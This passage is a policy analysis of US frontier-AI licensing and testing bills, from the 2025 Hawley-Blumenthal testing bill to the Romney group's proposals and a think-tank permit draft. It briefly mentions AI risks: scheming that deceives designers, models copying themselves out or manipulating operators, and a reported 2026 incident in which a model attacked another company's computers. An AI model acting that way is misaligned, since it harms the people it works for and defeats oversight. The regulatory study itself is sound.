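On September 29, 2025, Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate, with Blumenthal as cosponsor. The bill settled two questions the framework had left open by covering AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and making it unlawful to deploy one without meeting certain duties. Unlike the framework, it does not create an independent oversight body, cover high-risk uses or require a license. Of the framework's four programs, the bill kept only testing, which the government would now conduct itself.

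The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Under section 4, every developer of a covered system would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as the system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying. Deployment includes selling access to a model and releasing its weights openly, but not using the model inside the company that developed it.

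A violation would cost at least $1 million a day. The fine applies to a developer that refuses to take part, even if it has deployed nothing. A company becomes a developer as soon as it takes steps to start a training run. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged the amount high enough to hurt even the largest companies. The minimum fine for a full year would be $365 million, which a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue might be willing to pay, but the bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose more.

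The Secretary could propose a new definition of a covered system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Each of the reductions in the threshold that Altman had expected would therefore need congressional approval. The Center for AI Policy had wanted the regulator to adjust the threshold itself.

The program would offer classified tests, in which expert red teams try to defeat a model's safeguards, and give each developer a formal report on the risks. The tests would measure the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident", which includes attacks on critical infrastructure, scheming (a system deceiving the people who design or operate it), and any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Ordinary chatbots often behave contrary to their instructions. Such a broad definition does little harm in a program that collects data, but if a later law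 made it a ground for revoking licenses, an official could revoke almost any license.

### A license or a duty to undergo testing

To deploy a model lawfully under the bill, a developer has to participate in the program and supply what the Secretary requests. No official has to approve the model, and it does not have to reach a particular score. A developer could receive a report describing serious dangers and release the model the next day. The containment measures that the department develops are only recommendations. The text therefore does not support Biometric Update's description of the scheme as "pre-market approvals" inside an energy agency.

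Hawley described the bill's purpose as "common-sense testing and oversight" that would leave Congress and the public better informed. The bill requires developers to have their models tested and bans deployment if they do not comply. This is stricter than a duty to file reports, since the government can demand a model's weights and run its own tests, but the Secretary does not issue licenses and so cannot suspend them.

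The bill does not define "participate." If the Energy Department decided that a developer was not participating until the tests were over, every release would have to wait for the department, and a slow test would in effect be a refusal. A developer could argue that section 4 lists its duties and that waiting for a result is not among them. The senators could have added a sentence requiring every test to finish before release. The developer's reading seems the better one, but a company facing a penalty of $1 million a day might prefer to wait.

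The bill could also force a model off the market if its developer stopped cooperating. Deployment includes providing access, so the developer would probably break the law each day it kept selling a covered model. It could cure the violation by handing over the missing material, however dangerous the model was. The ban restricts open-weight models even less. The bill defines deployment as something a developer does, so another company that only hosts copies would probably not be "deploying" the model.

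Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) agreed that the bill gives the Energy Department no regulatory oversight of developers, but called its compulsory information requirements and penalties a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. That growth is not certain, but the senators plainly wanted something more permanent. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", and update it every year. The program would also develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The plan and these options would be only advice unless Congress passed another law.

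The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The deployment ban has no end date, although it would make little sense to punish a developer for failing to join a program that no longer existed. The duty to participate would also begin before the program had to exist, since the Secretary would have up to 90 days to create it.

Daniel Ho, of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has warned that testing before release "is not enough" and should be followed by reports of adverse events, according to Biometric Update. The framework had made incident reporting a condition of the license, but the 2025 bill dropped it. If an agency is later given the power of revocation, it will rarely have grounds to use it without information about models after their release. The bill provides no new money, whereas Graham and Warren would have authorized $500 million a year for their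 commission. If releases don't have to wait for results, a shortage of staff would produce superficial tests rather than delays.

None of these proposals has come to a vote in the full Senate. The framework never became a licensing bill. LegiScan lists only one action on the Graham-Warren bill, its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act was referred to the Commerce Committee, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. The bill will also expire unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

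## The Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework and how its license became a power to prohibit

Between the Blumenthal-Hawley framework of 2023 and the testing bill of 2025, four other senators proposed requiring a federal license to release frontier models: Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine. They attached their framework to an April 16 letter to the four senators who led the Senate's AI working group (U.S. Senate letter, 2024). Eight months later, Romney, Reed, Moran and King introduced a bill based on the framework, but it dropped the license and let developers release a model unless an official prohibited it.

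The letter has no legal force. The senators called it "an attempt to start a dialogue", and *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a release from Senator Jack Reed's office, invited comments until May 17. *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, mistakenly lists the letter as "enacted by the United States federal government" on the day the senators sent it, although neither chamber voted on it.

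### A license for release, in tiers

The framework would cover only models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the computing threshold from Biden's Executive Order 14110 and wanted the government to reconsider it regularly.

Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware would have to vet their customers and report large purchases. Developers would have to notify an oversight body before starting a training run, but would not need its permission. They would also have to protect the model from theft and build in safeguards against the development of biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

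To release a model, a developer would have to "undergo evaluation and obtain a license". The evaluation would consider only the safeguards against the four risks, so the oversight body could not refuse a license on the grounds that a model defamed people or discriminated against borrowers.

The license would come in tiers that determined how widely the developer could share the model. The licensing body might allow open-source release of a low-risk model but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers or limited public use. This is more flexible than simply approving or rejecting a model. For example, the body could license a model with worrying virology skills only for research hospitals, then move it to a wider tier after seeing how they used it.

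Moving a model to a narrower tier would be harder, because the framework has no clause on suspending, revoking or narrowing a license. If the body later tried to limit a publicly licensed model to vetted customers, the developer could cite *Seatrain*, in which the government lost after narrowing a shipping certificate. In the open-source tier, even an express power to revoke would achieve little, so mistakes in granting those licenses would be the hardest to correct.

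The senators offered four candidates for the oversight body:

- a new interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States
- the Commerce Department, which could use its standards institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security
- the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and has long handled classified information
- a new agency

An interagency body would bring together specialists in weapons, disease and computer security, but it would probably take longer than a single department to withdraw a license, because several agencies might have to agree.

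### What the framework left out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, sent comments on the last day of the comment period. It called the framework "an excellent first step" but thought the list of risks was too short, because it covered only people misusing a model. MIRI wanted to add what it called model autonomy, such as a model launching a cyberattack to get more resources, copying itself out of its developer's computers, or manipulating its operators. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to test for such behavior.

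Adding this risk would also change when the government has to act. Most people who want to misuse a model can't do so until its developer releases it, so a check just before release may be early enough. But a model that acts on its own can do damage earlier, during training or internal testing. MIRI therefore asked for evaluations during development as well as before release.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, an AI tools company. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called this a "loss of control" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). A license required only for release would not prevent such an attack by a model still in testing.

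MIRI acknowledged that autonomy is harder to test than misuse. To test for misuse, experts can choose the most dangerous tasks and see whether a novice can complete them with the model's help. An autonomy test has to establish everything a model can do, and researchers had no reliable way to know whether they had found all its abilities. An agency would have struggled in 2024 to defend refusing a license on such evidence. MIRI thought this difficulty was a reason to start the research early.

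Like Altman, MIRI expected the compute threshold to need lowering. It wrote that the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later with an eighth as many, about 1.25 × 10^25, and would not need a license. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold quickly.

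MIRI also recommended treating a model with public weights as if it had never been trained to refuse dangerous requests, because anyone who has the weights can undo that training quickly and cheaply. If the oversight body followed this advice, it could not put a model in the open-source tier merely because the model usually refused to help with weapons.

IBM opposed licensing altogether. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), the company wanted Congress to make developers and users liable in court for the harm they cause. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who had conceded to Senator Graham in 2023 that some AI tools might need a license, told a Senate briefing that the country did not need a licensing regime. IBM also argued that many outside developers examining an open-source model would find more dangers than one company checking its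 own product. They might well, but a flaw that lets a model help with weapons is hard to fix once the weights are public.

The Senate's leaders showed little interest in the framework's subject. In May 2024, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer issued a bipartisan road map for AI legislation. Roll Call reported that the road map and its associated material mentioned existential risk only once. Romney thought his proposal was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses".

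Narayanan, Ji and colleagues at CSET (2025) compared the framework with four other proposals in *AI Governance at the Frontier*. They found it much shorter and less specific than the others, and noted that it set no consequences for violations. One of the others was California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. By their account, the bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, barred them from offering a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the state's attorney general sue to enforce it. It would therefore have given officials a way to act against a model already in use without licensing anyone, whereas the senators' framework proposed a license but no way to revoke it.

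### The bill of December 2024

The four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on December 19, 2024, as S. 5616. Hassan's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, promised evaluations "similar to CFIUS", the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, and a "presumption of approval". In April, that committee had been one possible model for organizing the oversight body. By December, the sponsors had also adopted the committee's legal approach, a power to prohibit. Moran credited feedback from the tech industry, government and others, but did not explain why the sponsors had dropped the license.

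The bill effectively creates a presumption of approval, because an official who wanted to stop a release would have to justify the decision. The phrase itself does not appear in the text.

Section 3 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes to Congress at least every two years but, contrary to MIRI's advice, could not make them. The section also limits the bill to models "accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, this would exclude models that have not yet been released, which are the ones the pre-release review is meant to cover. A court would probably avoid that result, perhaps by counting the developer's employees as users, but the drafters should have written "intended for users".

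Section 4 would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, headed by a new Senate-confirmed Under Secretary. Section 5 would give the Under Secretary a year to design what the sponsors called a "take-home test", an evaluation that developers would run on their own models. The test would cover the framework's four risks as well as radiological threats.

The evaluation would measure how much a model adds to a "baseline risk", defined as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to any covered frontier model. So if a rival already sold a model that could help someone make a nerve agent, a developer could not argue that its own equally dangerous model added nothing.

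Section 5 also forbids the Under Secretary from requiring the evaluation to test for any other risk. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation nevertheless described the bill as a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment" in MacKenzie's statement, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. The bill's text supports only part of that claim. A cyber evaluation might catch a model that breaks into computers on its own, but the Under Secretary could not require a separate test of whether a model deceives its operators.

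Under sections 6 to 8, the government's standards institute could offer developers technical help, and developers would have to follow federal standards for cybersecurity and red-teaming. Owners of the largest data centers would report the centers' locations, and sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would check their foreign customers. The bill drops the framework's requirement to give notice before training. Section 8(d) requires notice only from a person "seeking to deploy" a model, who would send it to the Under Secretary with the evaluation results.

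The Under Secretary could then review the model but would not have to. The Under Secretary could prohibit its release only after reviewing it and finding that it poses "insufficiently mitigated" national security risks of the kinds the bill lists. A developer that ignored the red-teaming standards but had a safe model could face a fine, but the Under Secretary could not block the release.

The bill also dropped the April framework's tiers. It refers only to prohibiting "deployment", and it is unclear whether the Under Secretary could prohibit the release of a model's weights while allowing paid access. If a developer promised to sell only to vetted customers, the Under Secretary might decide that this reduced the risk enough, but the bill provides no way to make the promise binding. Under the April framework, that limit would have been part of the license.

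Section 9 sets fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking any of the bill's requirements. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill made $1 million a day the minimum fine.

### From notice to appeal

Suppose Congress had passed the bill and the Under Secretary accepted a developer's notice on March 1, 2027. If officials took all the time the bill allows, and the developer responded to each decision the day it arrived, the case would run as follows.

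| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The Under Secretary accepts the notice, which starts a 90-day period |
| May 29 | Last day to finish the review |
| June 3 | Last day to tell the developer that the Under Secretary has prohibited the model; the developer requests a rereview |
| August 31 | Last day to finish the rereview |
| September 5 | Last day to announce the result; the developer appeals to the Secretary of Commerce |
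| December 4 | Last day for the Secretary to confirm or change the decision |

The whole process would take about nine months. A developer that skipped the rereview and appealed on June 3 would have the Secretary's answer by September 1. Nothing in the bill would lift the prohibition during a rereview or an appeal, so the developer would have to keep the model off the market. The bill does not mention lawsuits, but the developer could presumably challenge a final decision under the Administrative Procedure Act.

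The 90 days are a maximum, so in an urgent case the Under Secretary could finish the review and prohibit the model within days, provided the developer had given notice. The bill does not provide for a temporary order during the review.

The Under Secretary can prohibit a model only after finding a risk and notifying the developer within five days of finishing the review. If the Under Secretary finished the review on May 29 but did not notify the developer until June 4, the developer could argue that the power to prohibit the model had lapsed, even if the finding was correct.

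### Releasing a model during the review

Section 9(a) forbids anyone to deploy a model "that has been prohibited". Nothing else in the bill requires a developer to wait for the review. Section 8(d) requires the evaluation and the notice but does not specify how long before release they must occur. In the example, the developer could apparently release its model on March 2 without breaking the law.

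The Secretary of Commerce could close this gap by requiring notice at least 95 days before release, since Section 8(e) allows regulations that set "timelines" for the section's requirements. That would give the Under Secretary time to finish the review and announce the result. A developer that released its model sooner would risk the daily fine but not prison, because the prison term applies only to a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited. But the Secretary would not have to issue such a regulation, and even with one, the developer could lawfully release the model on the 96th day if it had heard nothing.

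Without a waiting period, the effect of prohibiting a model after an early release would depend on how the company had released it. The definition of "deploy" includes to "otherwise provide access" to a model, so a company that ran the model on its own servers would probably break the law if it continued to serve customers after the Under Secretary prohibited the model on June 3. If the company had instead published the weights on March 2, it would have done so lawfully, and the prohibition would come too late to prevent their release.

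The April framework would have allowed open-source release only for models that the oversight body had licensed for that purpose. The bill would let a developer publish the weights of a high-risk model while officials were still reviewing its test results, unless the Secretary set a waiting period.

### A danger discovered after release

The other gap would be harder to close by regulation. Suppose the Under Secretary raised no objection to the model in May 2027, and in January 2028 researchers found that it could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The Under Secretary could begin a review only after receiving a notice from a person "seeking to deploy" the model, and would have had to finish it within 90 days, long before January. Without a review, the Under Secretary could not prohibit the model.

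A court would probably reject an official's argument that a company selling access every day is always "seeking to deploy" its model and so owes the Office a new notice, since the same argument would require a new evaluation every day. The Office could probably review and block a new version of the model, because the bill counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer, but the company could keep selling the existing, dangerous version.

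Section 9(b) partly solves the problem by letting the Attorney General ask a federal court for "appropriate relief" to enforce the Act. If a developer had hidden bad test results, a judge might order it to withdraw the model. But if the developer had followed every rule, the court would have no violation to remedy, however dangerous the model turned out to be. The April framework did not cover this case either, but a license would have given the senators an obvious place to add a power of suspension.

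Congress never debated these points of the bill. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) praised the bill the day after its introduction but acknowledged that it had arrived too late to pass. FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), a page of the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, lists no action after the bill's introduction. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, though bills in 2026 revived the idea of letting officials block a release.

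### Money, staff and independence

The bill would authorize $50 million for the Office, without specifying a year or authorizing any later funding. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The Office could hire, pay and dismiss up to 50 employees outside the usual civil service rules, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. The bill does not guarantee that the Office would hire 50 people this way or that they would all be technical, although the Center for AI Policy described them as "a team of 50 technical experts". Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Energy Department, would each have to lend the Office at least one person for a year or more.

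A 2026 estimate for CAISI gives an idea of how far the money would go. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calculated that a technical employee would cost the center about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, 50 would cost $17.5 million a year. IFP put CAISI's current funding at about $15 million a year and estimated that the center needed $26 million for a minimal program or $84 million to do everything the administration had asked of it.

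Some of that work, such as representing the country in international standards bodies, would not be the Office's job. The closest matches to its duties are developing evaluations and standards, at $24.6 million a year, and monitoring AI and running evaluations, at $13.7 million. With IFP's allowances for overhead, contractors and computing, these come to about $50 million a year, before support staff. The bill's figure therefore looks reasonable as an annual budget but much too small if it had to fund the Office for several years. The Office would also have to police chip sellers and data centers, which the estimate does not cover.

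Having developers run the tests would save the government money but make officials depend on the companies' results. MIRI had warned against letting AI companies grade "their own homework" and asked for external audits. The bill lets the Under Secretary demand "additional materials" for a review, but it gives the Office no express right to run its own tests on a model.

The workload could also grow quickly. If ten companies each released four covered models a year, and every review took 90 days, the Office would be conducting about ten reviews at a time, with five of its 50 special hires available for each. Because reviews are optional, an overworked Office could skip some of them. Under the April framework, companies waiting for a license would have had a reason to lobby for a larger budget.

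Narayanan and colleagues found that four of the five proposals they compared depended on the government having enough technical talent. Events since then suggest this is a weak assumption. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June a House committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill to give the center a permanent legal basis and authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Obernolte at a July hearing that the center could use more money and that people who can test these models easily earn more in the private sector.

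By November 2026 the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' version of the same story, *AP sources* (2026).

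An official who can prohibit a model would face stronger political pressure than one who only tests it. The Senate would have to confirm the Under Secretary, but the bill does not protect that official from dismissal. The Secretary of Commerce, a member of the President's cabinet, could also overturn any prohibition on appeal.

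## Draft bills and licensing plans from think tanks

Neither of the two Senate frameworks had a clause on suspending or revoking a license. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had urged Congress to enact the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, wrote its own complete bill, with permits for several stages of a model's life cycle and an emergency power to suspend them. It posted the draft, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, on March 11, 2024, and announced it to the press on April 9 in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a week before Romney and his colleagues sent their letter.

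Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reviewed the bill clause by clause in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* (2024) and judged it thoughtful but flawed. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, also examined its provisions and attacked it in *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called it an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government bar on speech before publication.

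### The agency and its tiers

The draft would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration under an administrator appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. These rules respond directly to concerns about regulatory capture, but they would make it harder to recruit experts. The agency could partly offset this by hiring faster than usual and paying up to 150 percent of base salary in many posts. An acquaintance with political experience, who read the draft at Mowshowitz's request, objected mainly to creating a new agency, arguing that an existing one could start work and enforce the rules sooner.

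The agency would sort AI systems into four tiers. A system trained with fewer than 10^24 operations would start in the low-concern tier, where its developer would have no duties. At 10^24 operations, it would become a medium-concern system. That threshold is a hundredth of the 10^26 operations in the Senate proposals, and Mowshowitz thought it was too low.

Crossing 10^24 would not by itself require a permit, but the developer of a medium-concern system would have to register its training plan, stating who was training the system, where, for what purpose and the maximum computing power they would use. It would then test the system every month. If the system scored 80 percent on any of several benchmarks named in the draft, the developer would have to report the result and stop training, because the system would now be in the high-concern tier. Mowshowitz noticed that registration also requires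 the system's final benchmark scores, which nobody can know before training it.

The draft requires permits starting at the high-concern tier. This tier covers systems with at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, and also systems "at or very near the frontier", on the theory that no one yet fully understands the threats they pose. The draft sensibly combines the two kinds of threshold that Altman had discussed with Senator Ossoff. It uses computing power to identify the models that need monitoring, then tests to determine which of them need permits. A developer that reached the frontier with fewer than 10^24 operations would still escape the monthly tests, at least until the agency changed the threshold or noticed the model.

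The agency would have 12 months to define the top tier, "extremely high-concern" systems, and 30 months to write the requirements for deploying them. It would consider whether the developer had mathematical proof that the system was aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its designers intend, and whether the system was inherently unable to replicate itself or help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz expected the answer to be no for practically any system in this tier, and he read the section as a ban that would last until researchers found better methods.

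### Four permits for one model

The developer of a high-concern system would need separate, narrow permits for its hardware, for training, for possessing the weights and for deployment.

| Permit | What it allows | When the holder has to apply again |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Use of one particular collection of hardware | On substantially changing or adding to it |
| Training | Training one system with the features in the application | On adding features that the application did not mention |
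| Model weights | Possession of one set of weights | For any other set |
| Deployment | Offering the final version of one model to a specific set of users | On substantially changing the model or its users |

Altman had not made clear whether companies or models would be licensed. This draft would license models, which makes suspending a license a more credible threat.

The disadvantage is the number of applications this would require, since developers update their models constantly and the draft does not make clear what counts as a "feature". Mowshowitz asked Google's chatbot Gemini about the clause, and it answered that a new button for clearing the chat history might need a new training permit, while a change that made the model more efficient might not. Gemini's guess has no legal weight, but Mowshowitz pointed out that efficiency gains matter more for safety than a new button does.

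The draft would let developers of some systems, such as self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators, use a fast-track form of less than two pages. Chilson complained that the agency would govern even weather forecasting. Jason Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the draft explicitly exempted such models. If Mowshowitz described the form correctly, both men overstated their case, since a short form is a light burden but isn't an exemption. Mowshowitz objected that the list sorts systems by what they are for. He would have sorted them by what they can do, because a developer might train a very capable model and call it a search engine.

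The draft also has a grandfather clause for existing systems. A model already on sale when the law took effect would apparently hold no permit, so there would be none to suspend.

### Scores, panels and appeals

Officials would decide each application by scoring it. For a training permit, they would consider how well the developer had specified the system's maximum intended capabilities, whether it had a theory predicting how those capabilities would develop, what it would do if the predictions failed (including a complete halt), and how it would protect against the model escaping during training. For a deployment permit, they would ask for evidence that the system was "robustly aligned" and for plans to trace its use, monitor it and shut it down. They would also weigh the danger that it could help with bioweapons or hacking, speed up AI development, or spread on its own.

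The agency, rather than Congress, would decide how many points each factor was worth and what score an applicant needed. It could also demand outside audits, limits on computing power or liability insurance. Applicants would pay a fee, with exemptions for research and open-source projects. The draft does not specify the amount.

One of the scoring factors is the applicant's resources, abilities and reputation. Mowshowitz inferred that following the rules would not entitle anyone to a permit, and he worried that an administration could use the factor to shut out newcomers or people it disliked, such as Elon Musk. A company could also spend heavily preparing to train a model without knowing what score it needed. Yet he did not think fixed rules would solve the problem, because a determined developer would find a way around them, and rules strict enough to prevent this would be needlessly harsh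 on everyone else.

Scoring would also complicate revoking a permit. If a developer broke a hard requirement, such as keeping its weights encrypted, officials could point to the violation. But if a model passed with 72 points out of 100 and new evidence suggested that it deserved 65, it would be much less clear whether the agency should be able to revoke the permit.

The administrator would appoint human "AI Judges", and the agency would pick three at random for each application. The panel would have 60 days to decide, with help from private technical evaluators. It could approve or reject the application, attach conditions, or ask for revisions. The draft allows for the agency lacking the capacity to meet this deadline. In that case the applicant would presumably have to wait, unlike under OpenAI's 2026 plan.

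A rejected applicant could appeal to a board with a fixed membership, which could consider the whole case afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards. He argued that criminal courts give defendants several chances because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake, but here the company gets several chances even though the worse mistake is approving a dangerous model. Jules Robins, the only person to accept Mowshowitz's public invitation to read the bill, thought it was more balanced than that, because disagreements would tend to end without a permit and a second official in the agency would have legal standing to challenge an administrator who was not cautious enough.

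### How a developer could lose a permit

A developer would most often need a new permit because its plans had gone beyond what the old one covered. A deployment permit for a model sold to research labs would not cover offering the same model to the public, and a training permit would not cover features that the developer added later. The company could keep offering the approved version to the approved users under the old permit, but it would need a new panel's approval for anything substantially different.

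This gives the agency more leverage than it may seem, because it could tighten the scoring rules between applications. A new rule could skip the usual waiting period for review by Congress if the administrator found that delay would leave a major security risk in place. A court could set aside a stricter rule only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. Chilson called the result a one-way ratchet. A company that updated its product every few months would soon face the new rules, but a company could avoid them by continuing to sell an old, dangerous version.

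Knowingly breaking a permit's conditions would be a felony, as would lying on an application or going ahead with training after a rejection, with prison terms of 10 to 25 years. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the person knew, and a criminal trial takes far longer than an official would want to wait with a dangerous model on the market. Mowshowitz mentions no clause that would revoke the permit after a violation. He also found that using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for a permit would be only a misdemeanor, with six months to a year in prison. A developer that expected a rejection would therefore run less risk by not applying.

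The President could suspend permits by declaring an emergency over a national security risk related to AI. The emergency could last up to a year, and Congress would have to approve anything longer. During that time the government could also stop particular activities, require safety precautions, seize weights, limit access to hardware, or impose a general moratorium. These powers would apply even if the developer had not broken any rules. Ignoring an emergency order would be a felony.

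The administrator could act before the President approved, though the critics and the drafters disagreed about how long such an order would last. Chilson wrote that the administrator could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe wrote that the powers would lapse after two months unless the President approved. Both could be right if an order could last up to six months but needed the President's approval after two. Either way, an official could act immediately, which neither the Graham-Warren bill nor the Romney group's bill would have allowed for a model already in lawful use.

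Chilson also says the agency could halt research if a permitted model "proves too competent". He may have been referring to the plans that developers would have to make for halting training. If the agency could order the halt itself, it could in effect suspend a training permit based on a finding about the model's capabilities, without any emergency or violation.

It is less certain that the agency could revoke a permit in ordinary circumstances, such as after discovering that a panel had made a mistake. Neither Mowshowitz's account nor the center's list of the draft's key provisions mentions such a power. That isn't conclusive, since Mowshowitz skipped what he took to be boilerplate and described the remaining enforcement rules only as "standard". If the draft omits revocation, *Seatrain* would be a problem for the agency. The agency could reply that the draft requires courts to interpret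 it broadly to preserve the agency's flexibility, and that the Interstate Commerce Commission had no such provision. But a developer could point out that the emergency section expressly allows permits to be suspended, and argue that Congress would have included a similar power for ordinary cases if it had wanted one. The Supreme Court drew a similar inference in *Seatrain* from the different rules for trucks and ships.

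Mowshowitz strongly defended the emergency power, though with some discomfort. He asked what else a president should do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat to the country, and whether critics wanted the president to wait for Congress to pass a law. This is a persuasive argument for some emergency power, but it does not show that the power needs to include a moratorium on the whole industry or that a single declaration should last a year without further review.

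### From training permit to suspension

For example, a company planning to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^24 operations would register the plan and start training. If the model scored 82 percent on one of the listed benchmarks in the third monthly test, the company would report the score and stop training. It would then apply for permits covering its hardware, its possession of the weights and the rest of the training run. It could resume within 60 days if it filed all the applications together and every panel met its target, but it could wait 180 days if it filed them one after another.

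The company finishes training and applies to deploy the model to business customers. A panel approves the application within another 60 days, on the condition that the company checks its customers' identities. Some months later, the company wants to open the model to the public. Because this would substantially change who uses the model, the company applies again and continues serving businesses in the meantime.

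While this second application is pending, outside researchers find that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The panel can refuse to let the public use it. Stopping use under the business permit is harder, because the company has checked its customers as promised and has not lied to anyone. Unless officials have an ordinary power to revoke the permit, they need an emergency order. The administrator issues one immediately, and the company must cut off its customers or commit a felony. Before the order lapses, the President declares an emergency and suspends the permit.

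The emergency ends after a year unless Congress extends it. The business permit was only suspended, so it would presumably come back into force even if the company had done nothing to make the model safer. The company would still have good reasons to fix the model, including the draft's strict liability rules, under which it could owe damages without having been negligent. But the agency would have no obvious way to require a fix once the emergency was over. The corrected version might well count as a substantial change and need a new permit, even though the dangerous version would not need one.

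### Open weights

The company in this example could obey the order because the model ran on its own servers. If it had published the weights, suspending its permit would have stopped only the company. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which defends open models, concedes that they may be impossible to withdraw from circulation. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights "are shared globally in minutes" and that a ban in the United States would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. The article itself calls for a ban on dangerous models that fail a safety review, but acknowledges that this would first require finding a way to restrict access to them.

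Section 8(k) of the center's draft directs officials to consider both that an open-source system might be "difficult or impossible to remove from the market" and that voluntary and transparent development has benefits. It also forbids "automatic determinations", so the agency could not reject an application merely because the developer wanted to publish the weights.

Mowshowitz thought this section made no sense alongside the rest of the draft. A developer that publishes its weights can't trace how people use the model, keep it out of particular countries, prevent dangerous modifications, or shut it down. It also can't show that the model will stay aligned, because users can train the alignment away. An honest panel would therefore have to give the application no points on five of the deployment scoring factors. He concluded that the law should prohibit open weights in the high-concern tier.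 He also thought no compromise would satisfy both sides, because supporters of open models value the freedom that the draft is meant to limit.

He was right about the scoring, but his conclusion may be a little too sweeping. The high-concern tier includes models that are only near the frontier, whose dangers nobody has yet established. Testing might show that one of them was harmless enough to publish, and a panel could then reasonably grant the permit despite the zeros, though it could not grant it provisionally. AI Frontiers observes that the risks of models behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while a frontier model may have unfamiliar ones. A cautious agency could permit paid access first and consider open release a year or two later, when it knew more about the model.

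One scoring factor for the permit to possess weights is whether the applicant limits access to people who have the proper permits. Read strictly, this would require everyone who downloaded a high-concern model to have a permit too, so nobody could publish the weights for anyone to take. Chilson complained that open-source projects would have to verify their users' identities and make sure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called it false that all open-source projects would have to track their users, but his reasons were that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. Projects could have both of these protections and still have to check their users.

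Possession permits would give the government some control over copies of a model after its release. If an emergency order suspended the permits, American hosting companies and universities could no longer lawfully run the model, and established institutions would mostly comply. The order would do little about copies abroad or on private computers, and someone who wants a model's help with a weapon is unlikely to delete it because a permit has been suspended. The initial decision to permit or refuse release therefore matters most for open weights.

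### The version of 2025

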